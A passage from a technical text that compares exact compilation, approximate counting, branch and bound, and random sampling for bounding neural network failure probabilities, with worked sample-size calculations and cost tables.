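These networks are far larger than any that exact compilation has handled, but Wang and Tsiotras estimate the probability of each case from 100,000 random samples, because exact calculation is slow with so many inputs. Their theoretical guarantee is certain, while the results in the table are statistical, usually with more than 99.99% confidence. Running the network itself on 100,000 noisy inputs would answer most of the same questions at that confidence, except when the true probability is within about 0.7 percentage points of 95%.

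### How many runs a sample needs

Sampling requires only that we can run the network and draw inputs from the right distribution. Suppose we run it on n independent inputs and see no failures. If the probability of failure were p or more, the chance of this would be at most (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that the probability is below p at 95% confidence, we need

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 20 / (−ln(1 − p)) ≈ 3/p.

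For p = 10⁻⁶, this is about 3 million runs. If one failure turns up, the same claim needs about 4.7 million runs in total.

"95% confidence" means that a network with a failure probability of p or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The example network proceeds into a hazard with probability 0.01, so it should fail a test for "below 1%". That test takes 299 runs, and the network's chance of completing them all without a failure is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%.

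Three million runs take three seconds on a network that processes a million inputs per second. They take 35 days if each run needs a one-second simulation, and almost six years if each is a one-minute physical trial. A one-in-a-million limit may also be too weak, because a controller that makes ten decisions per second would reach a million in 28 hours.

Estimating a failure rate takes more runs than ruling one out, but not many more. If the true rate is p, 10/p runs produce ten failures on average, and the resulting estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of p about 93% of the time. This is a better guarantee than approximate counting gives at its usual setting.

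Baluta and colleagues' other experiments illustrate this. Some concern trojaned networks, which an attacker has trained to give a chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern. These queries cover 2⁹⁶ images, far too many to list. But the lowest share of successful attacks they report is 0.15%, which about 7,000 random images could estimate.

Baluta and colleagues acknowledge that sampling works when the event is common enough, but object that it needs too many runs for rare events and that sampling methods specialized for rare events lack the same guarantee. This is a good argument for counting only when failures are rare.

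Shih's convolutional network misclassified about 0.0054% of the images near a handwritten 0. A random sample of a million of those images would contain about 54 misclassified ones, enough to estimate the rate with a relative error of roughly 27% at 95% confidence. Sampling would take about a second, compared with eight minutes for compilation, so compilation is worth the extra time only if answering later questions requires the exact count.

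Exact compilation compares better with sampling when failures are extremely rare. BDD4BNN compiled most of its regions of 3.2 × 10¹⁴ images in minutes or hours. Sampling would need about 10¹⁵ runs to rule out a failure rate of one image per region, which would take 30 years at a million runs per second. If a region contains no failures, a SAT solver can also prove this without building a diagram.

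### When compilation pays

| Method | Networks | Answer | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact compilation | Binary inputs, step activations | Exact probability | Size of the diagram |
| Approximate counting | Binary inputs, step activations | Within a chosen factor, with a chosen confidence | Difficulty of the SAT problems |
| Branch and bound | Continuous inputs, ReLU and some other activations | Range that contains the probability | Number of cases |
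| Sampling | Any network we can run | Estimate or upper limit, with a chosen confidence | Rarity of failures |

Compilation has a large initial cost, but each query afterwards costs little. Suppose compiling takes three hours, about the average for one of BDD4BNN's harder networks, and the alternative is to sample a million inputs per second:

| Failure probability to rule out | Runs needed | Sampling time | Queries before compilation is faster |
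| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 3 seconds | 3,600 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 50 minutes | 4 |
| 10⁻¹² | 3 trillion | 35 days | 1 |

The last column is calculated with a new sample for every query. Several queries about the same network and input distribution can share one sample, so having a long list of safety rules to check isn't enough to justify compiling. Sampling is also easy to split across computers, and a thousand of them would reduce the 35 days to 50 minutes. A diagram that doesn't fit in memory may never finish compiling.

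A better reason to compile is that the input probabilities may change. Once we have a diagram, we can handle a new distribution with one more pass over it. With sampling, we can reuse old runs by giving more weight to inputs that have become more likely, but this quickly becomes inefficient. Suppose we have a million random images with 256 independent pixels, each white with probability 0.5. If that probability changes to 0.6 for every pixel, the old images are only about as useful as 44 new ones, because a few of them receive most of the weight.

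Compilation therefore makes most sense for a small, fixed network that has to be checked under many input distributions, or whose failures are too rare to sample. The diagram also has to be small enough to build. If it isn't, approximate counting is the natural alternative for rare failures, provided all inputs are equally likely.

A drawback of compilation is that it often requires changing the network first. In the earlier example, the deployed network with sigmoid activations proceeded into a hazard with probability 0.02, but the version with step activations did so with probability 0.01. A guaranteed range of 0.018 to 0.022 for the deployed network would be more useful than the exact probability for the step version.

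We can connect the two networks by measuring how often they disagree. If they give different answers with probability d, then

P(deployed network fails) ≤ P(compiled network fails) + d.

In the example, d is 0.01 and the bound is exactly 0.02. But d usually has to be estimated by sampling. If three million runs produce no disagreement, d is below 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence. Even if the compiled network's failure probability is exactly 10⁻¹², the deployed network's can then be bounded only at about 10⁻⁶. Sampling the deployed network directly would have given the same limit with the same number of runs.
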